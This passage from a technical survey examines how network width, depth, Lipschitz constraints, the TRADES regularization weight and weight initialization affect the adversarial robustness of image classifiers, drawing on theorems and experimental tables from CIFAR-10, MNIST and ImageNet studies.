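The proof covers finite sets of classifiers. For networks with continuously adjustable weights, von Berg and colleagues need a different measure, the average margin divided by L. They trained fully connected networks with widths from 128 to 2,048 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until training accuracy reached at least 99%. On CIFAR-10, both this measure and class stability increased with width and then levelled off. They estimated class stability with attacks, which can overstate the distance to the decision boundary. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 50%, far below that of the networks used in adversarial training.

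Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robustness on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das et al., 2026) gives a partial answer, again for a model that fits noise. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and a function with L = 1 reduces its mean squared training error to 0.25. If an attacker can move each input by 0.2, the function's output changes by at most 0.2, so the robust training error is at most (0.5 + 0.2)² = 0.49. On new data the error is at least 1, with or without an attacker, because nobody can predict the noise. Robust test error therefore exceeds robust training error by at least 0.51. A smaller L raises this minimum gap because it lowers the upper bound on robust training error, while the lower bound on test error stays at 1. A smooth fit to noisy labels thus does not guarantee robustness on new data, even when the network has all the parameters the law requires.

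More and colleagues use this gap to derive a lower bound on L. For the class of all smooth functions, the bound is of order n^(1/d), the same as the bound by Wu, Huang and Zhang. When they consider only functions with a small loss, the bound also depends on how far the attacker can move the input.

### Why a large network need not be smooth

All these theorems give a minimum size. They don't guarantee that a larger network will be smooth after training, because smoothness depends on the weights that training finds. A ReLU network with spare neurons can represent both the gentle bumps described above and a far steeper function that fits the same points.

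Peter cites a 2023 analysis by Bombari and colleagues of two simplified models. The first is a random-features model, in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and training adjusts only the last layer. It stays non-robust however many parameters it has. The second approximates a very wide network by a function that is linear in its weights. With a suitable activation, it becomes as robust as the law allows once P reaches about nd. Von Berg and colleagues list the corresponding question for classifiers as open.

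### Networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant

Some researchers build networks in which L cannot exceed 1, rather than relying on training for smoothness. If no layer increases the distance between two inputs, the whole network doesn't either. They achieve this with orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a layer's input without changing its length. The margin divided by √2 is then a guaranteed radius, which can be computed in a single pass through the network. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least ε, is a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

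A network of this kind with too few parameters can't compensate by becoming steeper, so it fits the training data less well. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), which first extended such guarantees to ImageNet, suggested that a lack of capacity was one reason certified accuracy remained low. Hu, Leino and colleagues found in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) that the best Lipschitz-constrained networks tended to underfit, and improved them by adding large orthogonal layers at the end.

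*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) showed that certifying a boundary can also take more capacity than representing it. Suppose the boundary between two classes has a sharp corner. On the outside of the corner, the points 0.1 from the boundary form an arc. To certify all of them with the same radius, the network needs the same score along the whole arc. A piecewise-linear network can only approximate the arc with straight segments, and a closer approximation needs more segments and therefore more neurons.

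Adding layers is harder than in an ordinary network. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) explains that the Lipschitz bound for the whole network is usually the product of the bounds for its layers, so any overestimate compounds. If each layer's bound is 10% too high, the bound for a 30-layer network is about 17 times too high, and the guaranteed radius shrinks by the same factor.

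Later evidence suggests that the main shortage on CIFAR-10 is data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports training 1-Lipschitz networks for 3,000 epochs without augmentation (random changes to the images, such as crops). One reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even for perturbations of Euclidean length 1, but all did much worse on test images. The paper concludes that capacity isn't the current bottleneck, but expects larger networks to help if the training set grew by a few orders of magnitude.

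*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) tested larger models with a 1-Lipschitz design that replaces convolutions with shifts of the feature maps. The table gives its CIFAR-10 results, where ε is the maximum Euclidean length of the perturbation.

| Training images | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified, ε = 36/255 | Certified, ε = 72/255 | Certified, ε = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
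| CIFAR-10 only | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| With generated images | 256 million | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| With generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without generated images, the larger network does better on clean images and at the smallest budget but worse at the two larger ones, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. At the largest budget, adding generated images improves the 256-million-parameter network by 11.6 points, and then doubling its size adds only 0.9.

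On ImageNet, adding parameters still helped at much larger model sizes. Without generated images, going from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy from 40.3% to 41.2% at ε = 36/255, and from 21.1% to 22.4% at ε = 1. This is consistent with the required number of parameters growing with the number of training examples, although the two datasets differ in many other ways.

Hu and colleagues also varied width and depth separately on 400 of the ImageNet classes, with ε = 1. At 32 layers, quadrupling the width, which takes about sixteen times as many parameters, raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. At a fixed width of 2,048, going from 8 to 64 layers raised accuracy from 22.4% to 26.9%. Among networks with one billion parameters, the one with 32 layers did best, at 30.0%, while a wider network with 8 layers reached 28.6%. The paper lists both 26.8% and 28.9% for the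 network with 128 layers and a width of 2,048, so differences of a point or two between these networks may not be reliable.

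## Whether wider networks are more robust

A wide network can represent a smoother function than a narrow one, but training may not find it. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020), Wu and colleagues used TRADES to adversarially train two networks of different widths, WRN-34-1 and WRN-34-10, on CIFAR-10, and tracked the two terms of the loss separately. The wider network, WRN-34-10, had a lower loss on clean images, as expected, but a higher penalty for predictions that change under attack.

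"Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?" (Wu et al., 2021) concludes that λ, the weight on the penalty for predictions that change under adversarial perturbation, should increase with width. The paper's results support this advice and show that width still improves robustness once λ is large enough. The evidence that width itself makes predictions less stable is weaker.

### Correct predictions and stable predictions

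A network is robust on an image if it classifies the image correctly and an attack does not change its prediction. Clean accuracy measures how often the network classifies unperturbed images correctly. Wu and colleagues introduced perturbation stability to measure how often its prediction stays the same under attack, whether or not that prediction is correct.

Wu and colleagues argue that the real trade-off in adversarial training is between clean accuracy and stability, and that robust accuracy results from the two. Clean and robust accuracy can't be simple opposites, because a network with no correct predictions has no robust ones either. Stability does conflict with learning, because a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable and becomes less so as it learns to tell the classes apart. They also found that robust overfitting comes mainly from a drop in stability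 late in training, and that clean accuracy contributes little.

Their published figures make it possible to divide the test images into four groups. These are the shares for TRADES at λ = 6, the usual setting:

| Test images | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and stable (robust) | 47.8% | 54.5% | 54.2% |
| Correct but unstable | 28.5% | 30.0% | 30.7% |
| Wrong but stable | 21.5% | 13.8% | 13.1% |
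| Wrong and unstable | 2.2% | 1.7% | 2.0% |

Stability, the sum of the first and third rows, falls from 69.3% at width 1 to 67.3% at width 10. It falls because the wider network makes fewer stable mistakes. Their share drops by 8.5 points, while the share of robust images rises by 6.4 points.

Among correctly classified images, the stable share is 62.7% at width 1, 64.5% at width 5 and 63.8% at width 10. Width 5 has the highest share and width 1 the lowest at all six values of λ in the study.

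About nine in ten misclassified images count as stable, compared with under two thirds of correctly classified ones, which is also suspicious. This is probably because the attack, PGD, raises the loss for the correct label, so it tends to push an already misclassified image further into the wrong class and leave the prediction unchanged. If so, the measure overstates the stability of mistakes, and any network that makes fewer of them will look less stable.

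The loss of stability is clearer in ordinary adversarial training. Wu and colleagues wrote a general form of the objective that includes it:

loss on the clean image + λ · [ worst-case loss − loss on the clean image ]

With λ = 1, the clean terms cancel, leaving Mądry and colleagues' objective. With this objective, the share of correctly classified images that are stable falls from 62.1% at width 1 to 59.3% at width 5 and 58.5% at width 10. TRADES, which directly penalizes changed predictions, seems to prevent most of that decline.

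### Robust accuracy at widths 1, 5 and 10

Wu and colleagues trained WRN-34 at each width with λ set to 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21, repeating every run three times. The perturbation budget was 8/255. For each width, the table compares λ = 6 with the value that gave the highest accuracy under PGD-20.

| Width | λ | Clean accuracy | Perturbation stability | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
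| 1 | 6 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |
| 1 | 9 (best) | 73.78% | 71.92% | 48.01% |
| 5 | 12 (best) | 81.59% | 72.00% | 55.61% |
| 10 | 18 (best) | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

At λ = 6, robust accuracy is 0.27 points lower at width 10 than at width 5. This is within the variation between runs, which was 0.39 points at width 10, so the result shows no benefit from the extra width but doesn't establish any harm.

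With λ tuned, robust accuracy rises by 7.60 points from width 1 to width 5 and by another 0.82 from width 5 to width 10. The first step multiplies the number of parameters by about 25 and the second by about four, but the gain per doubling of parameters still falls from about 1.6 points to 0.4.

At the best λ, all three networks have almost the same stability, about 72%, so differences in robust accuracy closely follow differences in clean accuracy, which rises by 7.81 points and then by 0.62 as width increases. In this experiment, wider networks are more robust mainly because they classify more images correctly at the same level of stability. This fits Mądry and colleagues' results, in which extra width mostly recovered clean accuracy.

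The exact value of λ matters little once it is high enough. At width 10, every value from 12 to 21 gives between 55.96% and 56.43%, and at width 5, every value from 9 to 21 gives between 55.31% and 55.61%. Tuning adds 2.25 points at width 10 but only 0.20 at width 1, where the usual setting was already close to the best. Zhang and colleagues had tuned λ on a small network and used the same value for larger ones.

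The general form of ordinary adversarial training gives a similar pattern. The best λ rises from 1.25 at width 1 to 1.75 at width 5 and 2 at width 10, with robust accuracies of 49.24%, 54.36% and 55.78%. Since 2 was the highest value tried, the best λ for the widest network may be higher still. The 55.78% figure is also a little odd, because robust accuracy at width 10 jumps by 2.1 points between λ = 1.75 and λ = 2 while clean accuracy and stability barely change.

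### Other attacks and datasets

The apparent lack of improvement from width 5 to width 10 at λ = 6 depends on the attack. Wu and colleagues also tested the networks with the Carlini–Wagner attack and two attacks from AutoAttack, FAB and Square Attack.

| Width and λ | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | FAB | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 5, λ = 6 | 54.50% | 53.14% | 52.13% | 56.79% |
| Width 10, λ = 6 | 54.23% | 54.02% | 52.68% | 57.64% |
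| Width 5, λ = 12 | 55.56% | 53.28% | 52.55% | 56.88% |
| Width 10, λ = 18 | 56.29% | 54.57% | 54.06% | 58.04% |

Under the three other attacks, the width-10 network is already more robust at λ = 6, by 0.55 to 0.88 points. Raising λ to 18 adds 0.40 to 1.38 points, compared with 2.06 under PGD. The problem with width at λ = 6 and the benefit of raising λ therefore both look larger under PGD.

The case for raising λ is stronger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and only 500 training images per class. At λ = 6, accuracy under PGD is 30.73% at width 5 and 30.48% at width 10. The best settings raise these to 31.57% and 32.98%. In a DenseNet, where each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, the best λ under PGD rises from 6 in a narrow version to 12 in a wide one, though the gain in the wide version is only about a third of a point.

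The study also includes an ImageNet test, which used a less compute-intensive form of adversarial training and fixed λ at 1. Doubling the width of a 50-layer WideResNet raised robust accuracy from 38.34% to 51.65%, even though stability fell. Width may improve accuracy more on a much larger dataset with many more classes, making the loss of stability matter relatively little.

The best λ also varies with the training method. Adversarial weight perturbation alters the network's weights as well as the images during training. With this method, WRN-34-10 already reaches a stability of 73.95% at λ = 6. Doubling λ raises robust accuracy only from 59.01% to 59.34%, and tripling it lowers robust accuracy to 58.72%. Values of λ recommended for each width would therefore not carry over from one method to another.

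### Width Adjusted Regularization

Trying six values of λ on a wide network means training it six times. Wu and colleagues proposed Width Adjusted Regularization (WAR), which tunes λ on a narrow network and then adjusts it automatically while the wide network trains. WAR assumes that the best ratio between the clean loss and the stability penalty is about the same at every width, even though the best λ changes with width.

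1. Train a narrow network with several values of λ and choose the best. For WRN-34 with a widening factor of 0.5, this was λ = 6.
2. Record the ratio of clean loss to stability penalty at the end of training. Call this target ζ. Here it was 30.
3. Start training the wide network with λ = 0.
4. For each batch, attack the images and compute the clean loss and the stability penalty.
5. Add 0.1 × (ζ − current ratio) to λ, but don't let λ fall below zero.
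6. Update the weights using the new λ, and return to step 4.

For example, suppose the clean loss on a batch is 0.60 and the penalty is 0.03. The ratio of clean loss to penalty is 20, below the target of 30, so the penalty is too large. The method raises λ by 0.1 × 10 = 1, which gives the penalty more weight in later updates. If the penalty were 0.02, the ratio would be 30 and λ would stay the same.

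The table compares this with keeping λ = 6 and with testing all six values. The hours are for a single NVIDIA V100 processor, and the totals for λ = 6 and WAR include 18 hours of tuning on the narrow network.

| Network | λ = 6 | Best of six runs | WAR | Final λ under WAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-1 | 47.81%, 30 hours | 48.01%, 72 hours | 48.06%, 30 hours | 9.12 |
| WRN-34-5 | 54.45%, 38 hours | 55.61%, 120 hours | 55.62%, 38 hours | 14.37 |
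| WRN-34-10 | 54.18%, 50 hours | 56.43%, 192 hours | 56.46%, 50 hours | 16.43 |

WAR matches the full search at every width and takes about a quarter of the time for the widest network. But much of the benefit is available without WAR, since a single untuned 32-hour run of WRN-34-10 at λ = 12 reached 55.98%.

Under AutoAttack, WRN-34-10 trained with WAR scored 54.73%, compared with 53.08% for the published TRADES network of the same size. Wu and colleagues took the TRADES figure from a public leaderboard and used a different learning-rate schedule, designed to limit overfitting, which may account for some of the 1.65-point difference. Their results also contain a small discrepancy. FAB alone reduced their λ = 18 network to 54.06%. AutoAttack includes a version of FAB, so it would normally give a lower figure than that for a similar network, but the reported 54.73% is higher.

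With 500,000 extra unlabelled images, WAR raised WRN-28-10's accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.53% to 60.02%. Doubling the width to WRN-28-20 brought accuracy to 61.84%, so extra width added more than adjusting λ in this comparison.

Not every paper adjusts λ to width. *SORA* (June 2026) follows the original recommendation and sets λ to 6 in all its TRADES experiments. Comparisons that do this may understate how well TRADES performs on wide networks. Other researchers change the network instead of λ. Huang and colleagues, for example, reduced capacity in the last stage.

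*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) gives some later support for a link between network size and the stability penalty. It compared TRADES with ordinary adversarial training for fine-tuning pretrained networks, and the advantage of TRADES grew with network size. This is consistent with large networks needing an explicit penalty on changed predictions, but a comparison of two methods doesn't show how λ should vary with size. TRADES also needs more memory, because existing implementations store the results of two passes through the network, and ordinary adversarial training is still the usual choice for large models.

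### The √(mH) bound

Wu and colleagues explained the lower stability of wide networks through the local Lipschitz constant of the loss, which limits how much an attacker can increase the loss. They proved that this constant is at most of order √(mH) for a fully connected ReLU network with width m and depth H. From this bound, they inferred that the constant grows as the square root of the width.

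The proof bounds the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input. This gradient is the product of the weight matrices of all the layers, leaving out any units that are switched off.

1. At the random weights with which training starts, the length of this gradient is at most of order √(mH).
2. During training, each layer's weights may move by at most R/√m in total, where R is a fixed limit. The attacker may move the input by at most ε. Together these change the gradient by at most about (R/√m + ε)^(1/3) · H² · √(m log m).
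3. If R/√m + ε is less than a small constant divided by H⁶(log m)³, the change in step 2 is smaller than √(mH). The bound from step 1 then holds for every input the attacker can reach.

For WRN-34-10, whose last stage has width m = 640 and whose depth is H = 34, the condition in step 3 requires ε to be below about 2 × 10⁻¹² times a small constant. By comparison, changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.7. The comparison is rough because a WideResNet isn't fully connected, but no adjustment of scale would bring realistic attacks within the theorem.

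The same condition keeps the weights very close to their starting values. In this regime, called lazy training, a very wide network behaves like a model that is linear in its weights. In real training, the weights usually move much further. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, trained fully connected networks without adversarial examples on MNIST1D, a small synthetic dataset. The steepest slope at any training example grew 63-fold during training at width 256 and 40-fold at width 65,536. The slope at the start of training is therefore a poor predictor of the slope at the end.

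Even within lazy training, √(mH) is only an upper bound, so a local Lipschitz constant that stayed the same at every width would also satisfy it. *Width Independent Bounds for the Local Lipschitz Constant of Deep Neural Networks* proves that, for smooth activations, the constant doesn't increase with width at the start of training or during lazy training. For ReLU networks with random weights, earlier bounds grow only logarithmically with width, and *Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives a revised bound on average sensitivity that levels off as width increases. *Optimal estimates for the ℓp-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) leaves trained ReLU networks to future work.

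Wu and colleagues measured larger local Lipschitz constants in wider networks during TRADES training. They estimated the constant as the largest ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient over ten attack steps. This estimate depends on the scale of the network's outputs as well as on how close images are to a class boundary. Wider networks fit clean images better, so their larger constants may only reflect larger outputs.

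Judging by the stability figures, growth in steepness like √m also seems to have limited practical effect. At that rate, a tenfold increase in width would make the function about 3.2 times steeper. If the gaps between class scores stayed the same, the guaranteed radius around each image would shrink to less than a third. Measured stability fell by only two points, so either the steepness grows more slowly than √m or the gaps grow with it.

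### Why the law of robustness does not conflict

Bubeck and Sellke's law seems to contradict these measurements. Under the law, the minimum Lipschitz constant falls as a network gets larger, but the constant Wu and colleagues measured rises with width.

The law limits how smooth a network of a given size can be if it fits noisy data, while Wu and colleagues measured the networks that training produces at a fixed λ. With all constants set to 1, the law's minimum steepness is about 18 for WRN-34-1, 3.7 for WRN-34-5 and 1.8 for WRN-34-10. A trained network only has to stay above this minimum, so it can become steeper even as the minimum falls.

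Extra width therefore makes a smoother fit possible, and a larger λ makes training favour it. At width 10, raising λ from 6 to 18 increased stability from 67.25% to 72.04% and reduced clean accuracy by 2.7 points. Bubeck and Sellke expect that a version of their theorem without label noise would have to account for how training works as well as what a network can represent.

In Shmalo's theorem for two-layer networks, the minimum for a ReLU network depends on the number of distinct surfaces along which the trained function bends. If many neurons bend the function along the same surface or cancel each other out, the minimum is the same as for a narrower network.

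In ordinarily trained networks, steepness can both rise and fall as width increases. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100 until the training loss stopped improving. They bounded each network's maximum steepness (its Lipschitz constant) from below by the steepest slope at any training point, and from above by the product of the limits for each layer. Both bounds rose until the networks were just large enough to fit the training data, then fell as width increased further. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) reports the same peak in convolutional networks and ResNets.

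The lower bound is the better estimate of the true value. In a two-dimensional example, Khromov and Singh checked a million points and found a steepest slope of 144, compared with a lower bound of 136 and an upper bound of 389. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the two bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude.

This rise and fall may explain why Wu and colleagues saw only an increase. Fitting perturbed images takes a much larger network than fitting clean ones. Li and Li's 34-layer WideResNets came close to fitting all their perturbed training images only at the larger widths, so widths 1 to 10 could lie mostly on the rising side of the peak. This is speculative, because TRADES and early stopping both change how closely a network fits its training data. Training much wider networks at the same λ would test the explanation. The average distance to the decision boundary did rise with width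 in the networks of von Berg and colleagues, which fitted nearly all their training images.

When training stops can matter as much as the network's width. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) studies infinitely wide networks under lazy training, on regression with noisy data. With early stopping, the error under attack shrinks with more data at the best rate any method can achieve. If the network instead fits every training example exactly with the smallest-norm function, its error under attack grows without bound.

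## Theory of width, depth and initialization

A network's initialization is the scale of the random weights from which it starts training. Zhu and colleagues studied how initialization changes the effect of width and depth on robustness. They hoped to reconcile Wu and colleagues' √(mH) bound, which suggests that width makes networks less stable, with Bubeck and Sellke's law, under which a smooth fit requires many parameters.

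### Average sensitivity and worst-case attacks

Zhu and colleagues measure robustness by the effect of a random perturbation. They take an input x, pick a random point x̂ within a Euclidean distance ε of it, and use the network's gradient to estimate how much the output changes:

average sensitivity = the average of ‖∇f(x) · (x − x̂)‖

The average covers inputs, random points and random starting weights. Zhu and colleagues call this average "perturbation stability", but a larger value means a less stable network, so "average sensitivity" is a clearer name.

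An attacker would choose the worst direction instead of a random one. Suppose a network has a single output, and its gradient at a CIFAR-10 image has length 1. A perturbation of length ε along the gradient changes the output by ε. A random perturbation of that length changes it by only about 0.014ε on average, because in 3,072 dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) describes average sensitivity as a weaker notion than adversarial robustness for this reason. Both changes are proportional to the gradient's length, though, so average sensitivity still gives some information about attacks on typical inputs.

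Unlike robust accuracy, average sensitivity ignores whether predictions are correct. Like the Lipschitz constant, it also depends on the scale of the network's outputs.

### Ten layers by hand

Common initializations draw each weight from a Gaussian distribution with variance c/m, where m is the number of inputs to the layer. LeCun initialization uses c = 1 and He initialization uses c = 2. NTK initialization, named after the neural tangent kernel used to analyze very wide networks, also uses c = 2 in the hidden layers but scales the first and last layers differently.

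The effect of c on a small change v passing through one hidden layer of m ReLU units is easy to work out.

1. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs. The change in that sum has a mean square of (c/m)‖v‖².
2. Adding up all m units gives c‖v‖².
3. About half the units are inactive and pass nothing on, which leaves (c/2)‖v‖².

Each layer therefore multiplies the mean squared gradient by c/2. Over ten such layers, LeCun initialization (c = 1) multiplies it by (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024, so the gradient shrinks to about 1/32 of its original length. He initialization (c = 2) multiplies it by 1, so the gradient keeps its length. With c = 3, the factor would be 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the gradient would grow to about 7.6 times its original length.

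Depth shrinks a LeCun network's outputs along with its gradient, so the smaller gradient does not by itself make the network more robust. The networks in this analysis have no bias terms, so halving one layer's weights halves the output for every input. A random LeCun network is therefore a He network with its outputs scaled down. The two make the same prediction on every input, and the same adversarial examples fool both.

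A trained network can't keep this advantage either. In such a network the output equals the gradient multiplied by the input, so for an input of length 1 the output can't exceed the gradient's length. Once the network learns to output 1 for such an image, its gradient there has length at least 1, whatever the initialization. Zhu and colleagues note that the shrinking signal makes deep networks with LeCun initialization hard to train, and they recommend a compromise on depth.

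*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that random ReLU networks of fixed depth almost inevitably have adversarial examples when their inputs are high-dimensional. If depth grows as a power of the input dimension, adversarial examples become unlikely, but only because the network computes an almost constant function, which is not useful.

### Bounds under lazy training

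Zhu and colleagues' main theorem concerns fully connected ReLU networks under lazy training, in which the weights barely move. For width m, depth H, K outputs and inputs of length 1, it bounds average sensitivity divided by ε, up to a constant factor:

- **He:** √(H³m/d) · e^(−m/H³) + √(K/d)
- **NTK:** √(H³m/K) · e^(−m/H³) + 1
- **LeCun:** the He bound multiplied by (1/√2)^(H−2)

In the He bound, the √(K/d) term comes from the random starting weights and doesn't depend on depth, which matches the hand calculation. The other term bounds how much training can add by moving the weights and switching units on or off, and it grows with depth. This is why depth hurts under He initialization even though the gradient's length at initialization doesn't change with depth.

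The table evaluates the He bound for ten layers and ten classes, in multiples of 1/√d and with constants set to 1.

| Width | Term from training | Term from starting weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 286 | 3.2 | 289 |
| 500 | 429 | 3.2 | 432 |
| 2,000 | 191 | 3.2 | 195 |
| 5,000 | 15 | 3.2 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The bound rises until the width reaches H³/2, which is 500 for H = 10, then falls and levels off. Zhu and colleagues interpret this to mean that greater width hurts under-parameterized networks and helps over-parameterized ones. At a width of 1,000, the bound's total rises sharply with depth, from 3.3 for five layers to 371 for ten and about 2,500 for twenty.

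For very wide networks, the new bound improves greatly on earlier bounds that grow like √m. With NTK initialization, width m = 10,000 and H = 10 layers, √(mH) is 316, while the new bound is about 1.05.

The evidence for the rising part is much weaker, because a rising upper bound doesn't show that sensitivity itself rises. The proof also relies on a result about wide networks that requires m to be at least of order dH³. This is far above the turning point, so the theorem doesn't really cover the widths at which it seems to show that width hurts.

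"Under-parameterized" is also a loose description. It normally means having fewer parameters than training examples, but the number of examples n doesn't appear in the bound. A ten-layer MNIST network of width 500 is exactly at the turning point, even though it has about 2.4 million parameters, or 40 for each of the 60,000 training images.

### Measurements on trained networks

The experiments support the predicted pattern better than the proof does. Zhu and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST at eleven widths from 16 to 16,384 and five depths from 2 to 10. With He initialization, average sensitivity rose and then fell as width increased, at every depth. Sensitivity increased with depth under He initialization and decreased under LeCun initialization. NTK initialization gave curves similar to those for He initialization, except in two-layer networks.

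Convolutional networks showed larger differences between depths. Of two ResNets, with 18 and 34 layers, the deeper one was more sensitive, but sensitivity rose and fell only slightly with width.

All these networks had ordinary training, and the study measured average sensitivity, not accuracy under attack. In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) attacked ordinarily trained networks with PGD and AutoAttack, testing each architecture at ten sizes. Larger networks were more robust. They also used a tool that detects known ways in which gradient attacks fail, and found no failures that would explain the result. Gradient masking, which Sun and colleagues suspected in their wide networks, is therefore a less likely explanation here.

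### Two-layer networks outside lazy training

A network that starts with tiny weights has to change them greatly, relative to their starting size, before it can output labels of ordinary size. Zhu and colleagues use this to give a condition under which training isn't lazy. For example, initializing every weight with a standard deviation of 1/m² satisfies the condition.

For two-layer ReLU networks with starting weights of size 1/m^c, where c is at least 1.5, they prove that average sensitivity divided by ε is at most of order

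(√(n log m) + n) / m^(c−1) · (1/√(n³m) + 1/m^(c−0.5))

This falls steadily as the width m grows, so width helps throughout the range the theorem covers. With c = 2 and n fixed, the bound shrinks like m^(−1.5), and doubling the width divides it by about 2.8. (Zhu and colleagues quote a faster rate, m^(−2.5), but that omits the larger of the two terms in the last bracket.)

The theorem requires a width much larger than n², which is 2.5 billion for CIFAR-10, and it holds only early in training. The quantity that the proof bounds also limits the size of the network's output, so for very large widths the theorem describes a network that has not yet learned its labels and whose outputs are still close to zero.

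In experiments on MNIST, two-layer networks that started with tiny weights were much less sensitive than lazily trained ones, and their sensitivity kept falling with width. Starting with even smaller weights made less difference than the theory predicts. This type of initialization need not reduce accuracy much. A ResNet-110 reached 92.14% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with it and 92.89% with He initialization.

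### Initial weights and attacked accuracy

Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, relate initialization to worst-case perturbations. They prove that, after t epochs of training, a perturbation of length ε changes a network's output by at most

ε · the product over all layers of (2^t · ‖W₀‖ + 2^(t+1) · ‖W\*‖)

where W₀ is a layer's starting weight matrix and W\* is the one that training converges towards. The bound grows with the size of the starting weights and with the number of epochs.

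The 2^t factor makes the bound extremely loose. For a two-layer network after 50 epochs, it contributes 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The product of the final weight matrices' norms is also a valid bound, and it converges as the weights do, so the growth with t comes from the proof technique. Ennadir and colleagues give a tighter bound that grows roughly linearly at first when the learning rate is small. They also show that the influence of W₀ shrinks over time if the loss is strongly convex, but a deep network's loss isn't strongly convex in its weights.

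Their experiments are more informative. Most use graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. The attacker adds or removes links. Drawing the initial weights with a larger variance made attacks more successful, by 5 to 15 points when the attacker could alter 30% or 40% of the links. Accuracy under attack rose during training and then declined, while clean accuracy levelled off.

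On MNIST, networks trained without adversarial training had similar clean accuracy across initializations, but their accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.1 differed by about 60 points between the best and the worst. Networks with small starting weights were more robust, which agrees with Zhu and colleagues' results for two-layer networks. Adversarial training might remove much of the difference.

### Convergence of adversarial training

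Gao and colleagues, whose capacity bound applies to robust memorization, also asked whether adversarial training reaches a low loss. The usual proofs for ordinary training don't apply, because the attacker changes the data after every update and an abrupt change in the attack can abruptly change the loss.

Adversarial training can be treated as a repeated game. In each round the attacker picks perturbations, which fixes a loss function, and the trainer takes one gradient step. If every loss were convex in the weights, a standard theorem would guarantee that the trainer's average loss comes close to that of the best fixed weights. A network's loss isn't convex, but a very wide network is almost linear in its weights near their initial values, so the guarantee nearly holds there.

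The result is that, at some step, the loss under the training attack comes within τ of the lowest worst-case loss (the loss under the strongest possible attack) available near the starting weights. This bounds only the loss under the training attack, so a network trained against a weak attack may still be vulnerable to a stronger one.

For a ReLU network of depth H, the required width is of order R⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷, or d² if that is larger, where R sets how far the weights may move. If R = 1, H = 10, τ = 0.1 and constants are ignored, this comes to 10²³ units per layer. Doubling the depth multiplies the R⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷ term by 65,536. Gao and colleagues point out that extra depth can only worsen their bound, which is a property of the proof and not necessarily of deep networks. The deep version of the theorem also requires projecting the weights back into the allowed region after each step, which practitioners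 don't do.

The theorem is useful only if a robust network exists near the starting weights. Gao and colleagues assumed this for general smooth activations. They proved it for one activation, the squared ReLU, but their proof required a width exponential in the input dimension d.

*Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) removed this exponential dependence for ordinary two-layer ReLU networks, without forcing the weights back. Its robust function is a sum of bumps, one per training point, each close to 1 near its own point and close to 0 near the others. A low-degree polynomial can approximate each bump, and a wide network can represent that polynomial without moving its weights far.

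The required width is polynomial in d and in (n/τ)^(1/γ), where γ measures how well separated the training points are. If all inputs have length 1, the closest two are δ apart and the attacker's radius is r, γ can be as large as δ(δ − 2r). If the closest two points are 1.22 apart and r = 0.05, γ is about 1.4. With n = 50,000 and τ = 0.1, (n/τ)^(1/γ) is about 14,000. If the closest two points are only 0.2 apart, γ drops to 0.02 and (n/τ)^(1/γ) rises to about 10²⁸⁵.

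One pair of near-duplicates can therefore ruin the bound, even if both have the same label. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues examined a sample of 500 CIFAR-10 images and found that probably only a very small fraction are too close to others. They suggest excluding those images and accepting the errors on them.

Both convergence results concern training loss, not error on unseen images. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) bound the latter in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*. For inputs of length 1, a random two-layer ReLU network has an output of ordinary size but a gradient about √d long, so a step of about 1/√d along the gradient is enough to flip the output's sign. If training moves each unit's weights by no more than a constant divided by √m, a step of that size still flips the sign afterward, whether or not the training was adversarial, and the error under attack on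 unseen inputs is at least 90%.

Ignoring constants, the theorem requires a width between d^2.4 and e^(d^0.24), where d is the number of values in an input. For CIFAR-10, the lower limit is about 230 million and the upper limit is about 960, so no width satisfies both. A width can satisfy both only when inputs have at least about three million values.

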